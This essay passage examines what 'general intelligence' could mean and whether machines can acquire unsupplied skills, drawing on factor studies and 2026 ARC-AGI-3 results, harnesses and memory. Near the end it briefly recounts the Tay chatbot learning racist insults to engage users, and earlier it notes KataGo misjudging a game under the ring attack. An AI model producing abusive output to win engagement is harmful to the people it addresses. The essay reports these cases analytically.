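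*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) describes a different way for a learner to improve suddenly, by learning one fact that links things it already knew. Suppose someone knows the height order of Ann, Bob and Cat, and separately that of Dan, Eve and Fay. If they then learn that the shortest person in the first group is taller than the tallest in the second, they can work out eight further comparisons. With 50 people in each group, one such fact would settle 2,499 others. Rydel derived the result for a very simplified kind of neural network, so it shows that such jumps are possible but not how often they happen in large models.

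Either way, a forecaster who tracks only the whole activity will get little warning. Tracking the parts gives more warning, but only if the list of parts is complete and someone also tests whether the machine can combine them.

### Joining specialists

Builders can also try to get a broad system by connecting narrow ones. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong's example favoring specialists over generalists assumed this was hard. One reader replied that it was a solved problem, because the weighted majority algorithm is already a provably good way to combine several programs' predictions. It gives each program a vote and reduces the weight of that vote when the program is wrong.

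Another comment pointed out that combining programs works when they are in the same area. Chess engines, for example, all rate the same position, so another program can choose between them. It is much less clear how a program that is good with people should work with one that predicts share prices, or who would design the connection.

Another suggestion was that each specialist should report a confidence score that falls as questions get further from its own area, so that the coordinator could trust the most confident one. Making such scores reliable is hard. KataGo rated its win as almost certain while it was losing to the ring attack, so a coordinator that relied on that rating would have lost too.

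The number of connections also adds to the work. Ten specialists that all exchange information directly form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a format both sides can use. A coordinating language model in the middle reduces this to ten connections, and ordinary text can serve as the common format. But every exchange then depends on the coordinator. If it passes information on correctly 98% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, a task with 20 hand-offs succeeds at most 67% of the time.

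He and colleagues found that their models were less accurate when they had to answer in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs, probably because the formatting was an extra burden. They also ran a small experiment in which a model had to turn a user's request into calls to other programs. Practice with single calls didn't carry over well to requests that needed several, but practice with several calls helped with both.

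If a model gets a step right with probability a, a tool gets it right with probability b, and the hand-off between them works with probability h, using the tool helps when b × h is greater than a. In 2023, GPT-4 got about 59% of three-digit multiplications right on its own. A calculator is practically never wrong, so it would have helped as long as more than 59% of the hand-offs worked. If a model already gets a step right 99% of the time, a hand-off that works 98% of the time makes the result worse, however good the tool is.

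## What general intelligence could mean

A language model with a calculator and twenty other tools has more skills than one without them, but somebody still had to choose the tools. According to the missing-general-intelligence objection, machines can't get past this dependence on people because they lack general intelligence. That explains the failure only if people can check for general intelligence separately from the failure. Saying that a car won't start because it lacks "starting power" only restates the problem. An empty tank is an explanation because anyone can look in the tank without trying to start the car.

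General intelligence could mean at least four things: breadth of skill, efficiency at learning new skills, a common factor behind test scores, or just a large bundle of skills under one label. The table applies each meaning to the same four cases.

| Meaning | Chess engine | Chimpanzee | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of skill | One activity | Many activities, few of them human | Very many | Very many in text, few in the physical world |
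| Efficiency at acquiring skill | None, once built | High for some tasks, low for most human ones | High for human tasks | Low in training, sometimes high within a conversation |
| Common factor | Exists only across a group of engines | Exists only across a group of chimpanzees | Exists only across a group of people | Exists only across a group of models |
| Label for a bundle | A very small bundle | A bundle that suits its habitat | The bundle people had in mind when they coined the term | A bundle with superhuman parts and missing parts |

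### Breadth of skill

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments (François Chollet, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019). By this standard a person has a great deal of general intelligence and Deep Blue has almost none.

Comparing a person with a language model is harder. Suppose the person scores 0.6 on written tasks and 0.9 on physical ones, while the model scores 0.9 and 0.1. If each kind of task counts for half, the person wins by 0.75 to 0.50. But if the written tasks are divided into ten subjects, such as law and medicine, and each subject counts as much as all physical tasks together, the model wins by 0.83 to 0.63 with the same task scores.

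The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this problem has no solution because there are far too many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weight them. For any formula that turns them into one score, another is about as plausible and gives a very different score. They also expect AI's abilities to stay jagged, or "strange" in their terms. So a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. On this view, KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is a blind spot from which we can infer little about its other abilities.

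This is a good argument against precise scores, but it doesn't rule out all comparisons. If one system is at least as good as another at everything, it scores at least as high however the abilities are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

However, even a perfect measure of breadth would not support the objection, because a machine's breadth is the range of things it can do. If someone says that a car can't follow an officer's hand signals because it lacks breadth, they are only saying that it can't do enough things, which doesn't explain why it can't do this one.

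### Efficiency at acquiring skill

Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote the paper, defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes three things into account:

- *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts to practise, whether from evolution or from its builders.
- *Experience* is the practice it gets.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on.

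If two systems start with similar priors and get the same amount of practice at tasks they didn't know in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

Chollet controls for priors and experience because builders can use either to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. He describes a program that stores every situation it has met and a good response to each, then handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. With unlimited examples, this program could master any video game, but it would fail as soon as it met a situation unlike its examples. A real case is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When the public got access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

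The definition also explains why skill at chess means something different in a person and a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have been good at learning it, and can probably learn other things too. In Chollet's terms, IBM's engineers were the intelligent system and Deep Blue was the "skill program" they produced. AlphaZero's training procedure, by contrast, produced both a chess player and a Go player. The procedure therefore has some intelligence in this sense, although each finished player can play only its own game.

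The same distinction applies to language models. Their training is very inefficient by human standards, since it takes vastly more text than any child hears. But once a model is trained, a user can explain the rules of an invented card game and the model may play it passably straight away. It is often hard to tell how new such a game is to the model. Chollet deals with this by distinguishing situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers, and the objection concerns the second kind.

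Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think that generality is a matter of learning. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, or even plan the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of what makes some learning more like Beth's.

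Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher, apparently wrote a comment under Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggesting that the nearest thing to a general module would be a "skill acquisition module". The comment adds that people can probably acquire a skill only if they can map it onto one of the few domains in which the brain thinks naturally. Someone with a few more such domains might seem superintelligent, because they could think about problems in ways nobody else could. So the module would have limits. Armstrong's post also raises the difficulty that a program able to write specialist programs for any purpose might need a general understanding of problems to begin with.

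Chollet does not claim to have found the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, raises the doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem also applies here, because someone has to choose which tasks to average over and how to weight them. A chimpanzee might do well on climbing tasks but badly on spelling tasks. Chollet responds by openly choosing human tasks, since those are the ones people care about.

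### A common factor behind test scores

In psychology, general intelligence usually refers to a pattern in test results. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He inferred that a single general ability, *g*, contributed to all of them.

To measure the strength of the pattern, researchers find the first component, which is the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The pattern is one of the most reliable in psychology. Factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance, education and health.

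In 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose there are six small, independent abilities, which a person either has or lacks at the toss of a coin, and three tests that each draw on four of them:

| Test | Abilities it draws on |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | a, b, c, d |
| Arithmetic | c, d, e, f |
| Puzzles | a, b, e, f |

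A person's score on each test is the number of abilities they have out of the four it uses. Each ability has a variance of ¼, so each test score has a variance of 4 × ¼ = 1. Any two tests share two abilities, so their scores have a covariance of 2 × ¼ = ½ and a correlation of ½ ÷ 1 = 0.5.

Now suppose that Spearman was right. Two coin tosses give each person a general ability worth zero, one or two points on every test. For each test, two more tosses determine an ability that only that test uses. The correlation between any two tests is again 0.5, and in both versions the first component accounts for two-thirds of the variance. No one can tell from the correlations which version is true, even though in Thomson's version no ability contributes to all three tests.

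If one test draws at random on a share p₁ of a large pool of independent abilities, and another draws on a share p₂, their expected correlation is about √(p₁p₂). For shares of 64% and 25%, that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A single general ability that correlated 0.8 with one test and 0.5 with the other would produce the same correlation. The two explanations also match when there are more tests.

Only an intervention could distinguish the two explanations. If a teacher could raise Spearman's general ability, scores on all three tests would go up. If Thomson is right, a lesson that taught ability *a* would raise scores in vocabulary and puzzles but not in arithmetic. Other explanations are possible. For instance, skills may help one another develop, as when reading makes arithmetic easier to learn. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistic, which is well established, from *g* as a cause,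 which is not.

Armstrong takes Thomson's side. In a reply under his post, he describes *g* as a correlation between specialised parts of the mind. He points out that a mathematician doesn't use mathematics to understand other people, though one might expect that if a single ability were responsible for both. He adds that the parts need not be correlated in an AI.

A common factor is also limited as an explanation because it only describes how the members of a group differ. If everyone were equally good at learning new skills, that ability would add nothing to the correlations, however important it was. Conversely, a group of chess engines would probably have a strong common factor across openings, middlegames and endgames because some run on faster hardware, but that wouldn't make any of them general.

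### Common factors in AI scores

Researchers have looked for a common factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Krakauer did this and describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the company Artificial Analysis, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity. All four studies found one dominant factor.

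| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

These percentages are higher than the human figure, but the comparison isn't fair because the models differ widely in size and age, and large differences in overall quality make all the scores rise and fall together. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. Size also matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study that found several factors, the largest of which, comprehension, correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

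The tests may also have too much in common. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* suggests, based on its own result, that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Developers also work to improve their models' scores on popular benchmarks, whereas psychologists assume that people haven't practised for an intelligence test.

*AGC-Bench* tested whether its creativity factor was just general capability. It removed the part of each score that was predictable from the model's accuracy on letter-string analogies, and the factor remained. This is weak evidence for a separate creative ability, because one reasoning test probably doesn't capture everything that makes a large, recent model better than a small, old one.

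After subtracting the common factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative. He reads this as a sign of specialisation, with models trading one skill for another, but the subtraction itself makes most of the correlations negative. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If the remainders varied equally across the five benchmarks, their average correlation would be −0.25 whatever the models were like, which is close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

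His analysis without the effect of release date avoids this problem and supports a milder form of specialisation. School arithmetic correlated 0.90 with coding but only 0.47 with graduate-level science questions. Krakauer also reports that the factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 77% among those from the following months. With only seven models in each period, this decline could easily be due to chance.

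The studies show that a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on others well, at least among models of a similar kind, but they don't show why. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "general achievement", because the scores seem to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. If general intelligence were only a common factor, language models as a group would already have it, so people who say machines lack it must mean something else.

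### A label for many skills

The term may not refer to anything. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, Magnus Vinding calls himself an "intelligence eliminativist", meaning that he sees intelligence as a large collection of tools and hacks. He compares it to a country's GDP, a single number that predicts a lot but depends on countless things. He also thinks it is misleading to say that people are more intelligent than chimpanzees without saying in what respect, because chimpanzees surpass people in some cognitive abilities.

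Economics from the Top Down's *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* argues that if intelligence is average performance over a set of tasks, the differences between people depend on how many tasks are in the set. Kasparov is far better than almost anyone at chess, less exceptional across all games, and even less so across everything people do. In the blog's first model, where skill at one task is unrelated to skill at another, the differences between people almost disappear as the number of tasks grows.

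That result depends on the tasks being unrelated. If n tasks have an average correlation of r, and people's scores on each have a standard deviation of 1, their average scores have a standard deviation of √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r). With 10,000 tasks, this is 0.01 if r is zero, but 0.71 if r is 0.5. The blog acknowledges such correlations and revises its model to include them. So a score can depend on the choice of tasks and still reflect real differences, much as GDP does.

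If "general intelligence" is only a label for a bundle of skills, though, the objection loses its force. Saying that a machine lacks it would mean that some of those skills are missing, and the obvious remedy would be to add them. Similarly, a low GDP doesn't explain why a country has too few hospitals if hospitals are part of what GDP counts.

### How general are people?

The objection assumes that people have the general intelligence machines lack. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, dispute this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it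 isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible functions. That is true, but almost all possible functions are patternless, and any learner could only memorise them. Chollet notes that the problems that arise in our universe are a special selection.

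Chollet describes better evidence of specialisation within that selection. In experiments that asked people to find the shortest route through a small set of points, they came close to the best answer very quickly. When asked to find the longest route, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and sit-ups would be correlated, and human bodies can climb Everest although they evolved for the savanna. But no amount of fitness would help on the surface of Venus. He concludes that people are general only in a limited sense.

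Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people aren't universal, and they use chess as an example too. But they are more impressed by how much people achieve outside the conditions in which they evolved. In vehicles of their own design, people fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale. Evolution never selected anyone for building aircraft, so If Anyone Builds It attributes these achievements to an ability to learn about things that people weren't born understanding. The same ability let Carlsen learn chess, a game none of his ancestors had needed, even though machines can reach a much higher level.

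Vinding gives much of the credit to culture, hands and vocal cords. Armstrong likewise emphasises that people build on what earlier generations learned, and that societies took a long time to reach their present power. Krakauer adds that most of what makes human thinking distinctive, such as writing and mathematics, appeared after the brain had stopped evolving substantially. These points show that no individual is general enough to design a submarine from nothing. But each generation still has to learn what the previous one knew, and a chimpanzee raised among engineers doesn't learn engineering. Vinding's own list of human advantages includes "a brain that can acquire culture".

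In practice, the two camps have similar views on learning. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed people at any human task, and at useful tasks beyond human reach. They would judge it by how fast it acquires new skills, and they say their definition is most similar to Chollet's, apart from the word "general". The one real difference is that they measure speed, while Chollet measures efficiency. AlphaZero trained for only a day, but it played millions of games in that time, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

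### Which meaning could support the objection?

The best candidate for general intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. A machine can have many skills and still be a poor learner, and a poor learner will often fail to pick up skills that nobody supplied. A general ability of the kind Spearman proposed could also explain such failures, if it exists, but correlations between test scores can't establish that it does. Defining general intelligence as breadth of skill, or using the term as a mere label, describes the failures without explaining them.

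If the only evidence that a machine learns badly is that it can't handle a road closure, then explaining that failure by poor learning is circular. Researchers have to measure the machine's learning on other unfamiliar tasks and see whether the result predicts how it performs on the road. Chollet built a test called ARC for this kind of measurement.

If general intelligence means learning efficiently, it comes in degrees, so people who object that machines lack it can't treat it as all or nothing. Suppose a person can handle a new traffic situation after meeting it once, while a fleet of driverless cars needs 1,000 examples. If the situation comes up 10,000 times a year across the fleet, the cars will have enough examples in about five weeks. If it comes up five times a year, they will need 200 years, unless engineers simulate it or supply the skill in some other way. An inefficient learner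 with a lot of experience can therefore match a person in common situations and still fail in rare ones.

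## Can a machine acquire a skill it was never given?

Written out as an argument, the missing-general-intelligence objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines have only the skills their builders supplied.
2. People who lack a skill can acquire it.
3. The reason for the difference is that people have general intelligence and machines don't.
4. So a machine will fail at any activity that requires a skill nobody supplied.

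For today's machines, the conclusion follows from the first premise alone. The third premise supports a prediction about how long their failures will last. Someone may fix a minor obstacle to learning, such as a setting that wipes the machine's memory, next month, but the failures should last much longer if the machine lacks general intelligence and nobody knows how to build it.

### Degrees of "given"

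Builders can give a machine a skill more or less directly:

| How the machine gets the skill | Example |
|---|---|
| Builders write it as code | Deep Blue's search through possible moves |
| Builders train the machine on the whole activity | AlphaZero's chess |
| Builders train it on the parts, and it combines them | GPT-4 writing a text with a new combination of language skills |
| It follows instructions during use | A language model playing a card game that a user has just invented |
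| It learns by trial during use and keeps the skill | A person learning to ride a bicycle |

The first premise is false of almost every modern system if only code counts as "given". If everything in the table counts, because the builders at least supplied the ability to learn, the premise is true of any possible machine, but also of people, whose ability to learn came from evolution. The objection therefore needs a definition of "given" between these two, and the most natural one excludes either the last row of the table or the last two.

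Deep Blue belongs mostly in the first row. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Deep Blue's engineers programmed a framework for chess strategy, and the machine then analysed many human games to develop its own strategy within that framework.

Whether AlphaZero acquired a skill it was never given depends on how the skill is described. DeepMind gave it the rules, a learning method and a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but no human games. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, also without human games, started with random moves and eventually won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Nobody gave these programs their judgement of positions, and human judgement would have been worse than what they learned. But DeepMind did choose the activity and train AlphaZero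 on it directly. If the skill is "playing chess", then DeepMind supplied it, whereas if it is "judging who stands better", AlphaZero acquired it, though in training rather than in use.

A current language model has skills from the second, third and fourth rows. It can, at least to some extent, recombine skills it practised separately, and it can follow instructions it has never seen. The open question is whether it can also learn by trial and error during use, and whether it keeps what it learns.

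### How people learn an unfamiliar game

The second premise has limits. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. But people do learn many things nobody taught them. Some of the best data on how quickly they do it come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 as the third version of his ARC test.

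In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In the games described in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The picture changes only when the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to try things out, form an idea of how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

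The designers aimed for unfamiliar games because a machine can do well on familiar ones by remembering. The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and green doesn't mean "go". Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. To check this, the designers looked at the programs that solve the games. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

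The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games without giving them instructions. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) has since recorded people thinking aloud as they play, so researchers can also study how players work out the rules and goals.

The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt. Games that failed this test went back to their designers, so the 100% reflects how the games were selected and tells us little about a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The second premise is therefore true of people as a group, but any one person fails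 to learn quite a few of these games.

A machine's score for finishing a level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline in moves and a is the number of moves the machine took, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

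### What could explain the difference?

The third premise is circular if "general intelligence" just means the power to acquire skills, so the term has to refer to something researchers can detect without watching a machine fail to learn. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such single thing exists. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, they think evolution has prepared people for some kinds of thinking and not for others.

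Another, more ordinary reason a machine might not pick up a skill is that developers usually fix a language model's weights, the values adjusted during training, before they release it. The model can use what someone tells it in a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its weights.

Limited memory is a related reason. A language model works with the text it is given, called its context, and the software around it may delete part of that text when it gets too long. The model can then lose what it learned there, just as someone who forgot each French lesson overnight would never learn to speak French, however quick they were in class.

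Another possible reason is feedback, which was nearly ideal for AlphaZero. Every game had an exact result, losing did no harm, and the opponent was always as good as AlphaZero, so even a small improvement showed up in the results. In Quanta Magazine's article, the roboticist Chelsea Finn adds that such programs had succeeded only where engineers could simulate the world perfectly. A driverless car can't practise police traffic breaks this way unless someone first works out how the police and the other drivers behave.

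Finally, machines may need many more examples than people. This is the objection in its acquisition sense, stated as a matter of degree, so it isn't really a rival explanation.

Researchers can test whether poor memory is the problem. If it is, the same model with the same weights should do much better once it can access its earlier reasoning. If the problem is a lack of general intelligence, better memory shouldn't help much.

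### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The table shows how the best score on the private ARC-AGI-3 games rose in 2026. All four results come from the foundation's standard setup.

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Progress was slow at first. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both newer than Opus 4.6, scored only 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The test may understate the jump in late July, because ARC Prize had time to run Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, which wasn't the highest (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The Decoder reports that Opus 5 solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, and that ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning.

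The percentages depend on how many moves a model uses, so they aren't shares of games won. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the baseline, which means finishing a level earns at least 4% of that level's points. A model that scores 0.50% overall can therefore have finished levels worth at most an eighth of the total points.

Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and never finishing the others. The second is probably closer to the truth, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally needs about as many moves as a person. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even when they won.

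### The same model with a better memory

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model receives and retains. The foundation's standard harness is deliberately simple and the same for every model. It gives the model no tools. After each move, it carries over only the text of the model's replies and discards the private reasoning behind the move.

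OpenAI thought this explained much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. On every move, the model had to work out the game almost from scratch, using only a list of its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history reached 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 grids, while a game can last hundreds of moves.

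OpenAI then let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises old history. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that a standard setup without any one company's settings keeps comparisons between models fair.

In September the foundation tested Astra both ways. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

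| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with memory and no reasoning effort than without memory at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts the difference at 34 points. Oddly, no effort also beats low effort in the standard column, possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

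So most of what Astra lacked on the standard harness was memory, and a lack of general intelligence is a poor explanation for a failure that goes away when the model can keep its earlier reasoning. But the model itself must also have improved a great deal between July and September, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two advantages in July and scored only 38.3%, on games that are easier than the private ones. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of memory with the effect of a better model. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

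Which harness is fairer depends on the question. People in the foundation's test centre could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions. The foundation replies that a machine with general intelligence should manage on the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. That is reasonable, since choosing what to note is part of learning, but nobody asked it of the human players. A drawback of the Provider Adapter is that the reasoning it preserves is hidden, so outsiders can't check what the model carries from one move to the next.

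Astra doesn't seem to need more experience than people within a game. On the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. However, this comparison counts only moves, and a model can think for any length of time between them. The best run on the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each win.

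By November, several companies had models scoring close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores probably come from harnesses that use the companies' own memory management, since the same page lists Astra at 99.95%.

### How unfamiliar were the games?

Astra's score is evidence of learning only if the games were new to it. The foundation worries about two kinds of preparation. In the first, builders who know the public games test a system on those same games. To show how little such a score means, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In the second, builders prepare a system for this type of game in general, for instance by training it on many similar artificial games.

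The foundation believes the second kind of preparation happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, hardly any puzzle of that type is new to it. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 on such puzzles. The grids contained only numbers and the instructions didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are ARC's colors for those numbers.

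In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Gaps this wide would be very surprising if both tests measured only how well a machine learns something new. Part of the difference must come from memory and exploration, which the older puzzles don't require. But it is hard to believe that models which learned so badly on ARC-AGI-3 scored over 80% on ARC-AGI-2 by learning alone.

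The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The model could evidently read the grid and make the moves, but people had supplied the approach in the game where it succeeded.

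Such preparation probably can't explain all of Astra's result. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games, and the private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. But companies had almost six months to study the public games, and training on similar games could have taught a model how to explore them. If so, exploring was a skill Astra was given, and it combined that skill with others to win games that were new to it.

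A model that had become a much better learner in general should also have improved on other tasks. The Next Web reports that on a broad index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Astra initially scored the same as the model it replaced, with gains on some tests and losses on others. This suggests the improvement was partly specific to tasks like these games. The evidence is inconclusive, because most tests in such an index measure what a model can already do rather than how well it learns.

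### Learning from a manual

Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, gave models manuals for games, much as a person who can't work out a game can read the instructions. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes how GPT-5.6 played the 25 public games and wrote the manuals, which other models then used. With the manuals, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, scored 96.4% on its better run. Grok 4.6 scored 89.3%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 59.1%.

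Agno's scoreboard doesn't show how much the manuals helped, because it has no run of Grok 4.6 playing the same games in the same setup without one. Grok had scored much lower, 2.11%, on the foundation's own test, but that test used different, harder games and a different harness. The manuals may also come close to giving away the answers, in which case the models showed that they can follow instructions.

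Agno gets its official scores by replaying finished runs on the foundation's server. This confirms that the moves win, but it doesn't show how the model came to know them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about learning by trial. It is better evidence that a model can acquire a skill from a text written by another model, without training or a human teacher. Opus 5's lower score shows that a good manual isn't always enough.

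People who object that machines lack general intelligence may reply that somebody supplied the skill by writing the manual. That is true, but the same is true of most human learning. Few people would say that someone who learned bridge from a book had failed to acquire the skill.

### Keeping a skill

Astra can learn a game in an afternoon, but its weights don't change. Unless someone saves its notes, it starts the next game of the same kind as a beginner. *Continual learning* means continuing to learn from new experience without losing old abilities, and people do it all the time.

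The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task worsens performance on an old one. Suppose a program has one adjustable value, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on an old task and (w − 3)² on a new one. After training on the old task, w is 1. Training on the new task alone moves w to 3, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 4. Training on both together would bring w to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A large model has billions of adjustable values, and training can often find settings that suit both tasks, but this is much easier if the old examples stay in the training data.

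Machines can change their weights during use. In *test-time training*, a program adjusts a model's weights on the few examples that come with each puzzle, then answers. In 2024 this method scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2025 a small model that used test-time training and artificial practice puzzles won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24%. The weight changes usually last for only one puzzle, so they don't accumulate and cause forgetting.

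The winner of a trial competition for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025 also learned as it went. It was a small neural network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. Its builders had no access to the hidden games, so it had to learn about them while playing. It scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. Its method was closer to organised trial and error than to understanding, but it shows that even a simple program can acquire something nobody gave it.

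Developers also have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to engage people on Twitter. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos says it learned that racist insults were the best way to do that, a skill its builders never meant it to have. Microsoft took it offline within a day. If the weights stay fixed, a company that tests a model before release can at least expect the same weights to be in use a month later.

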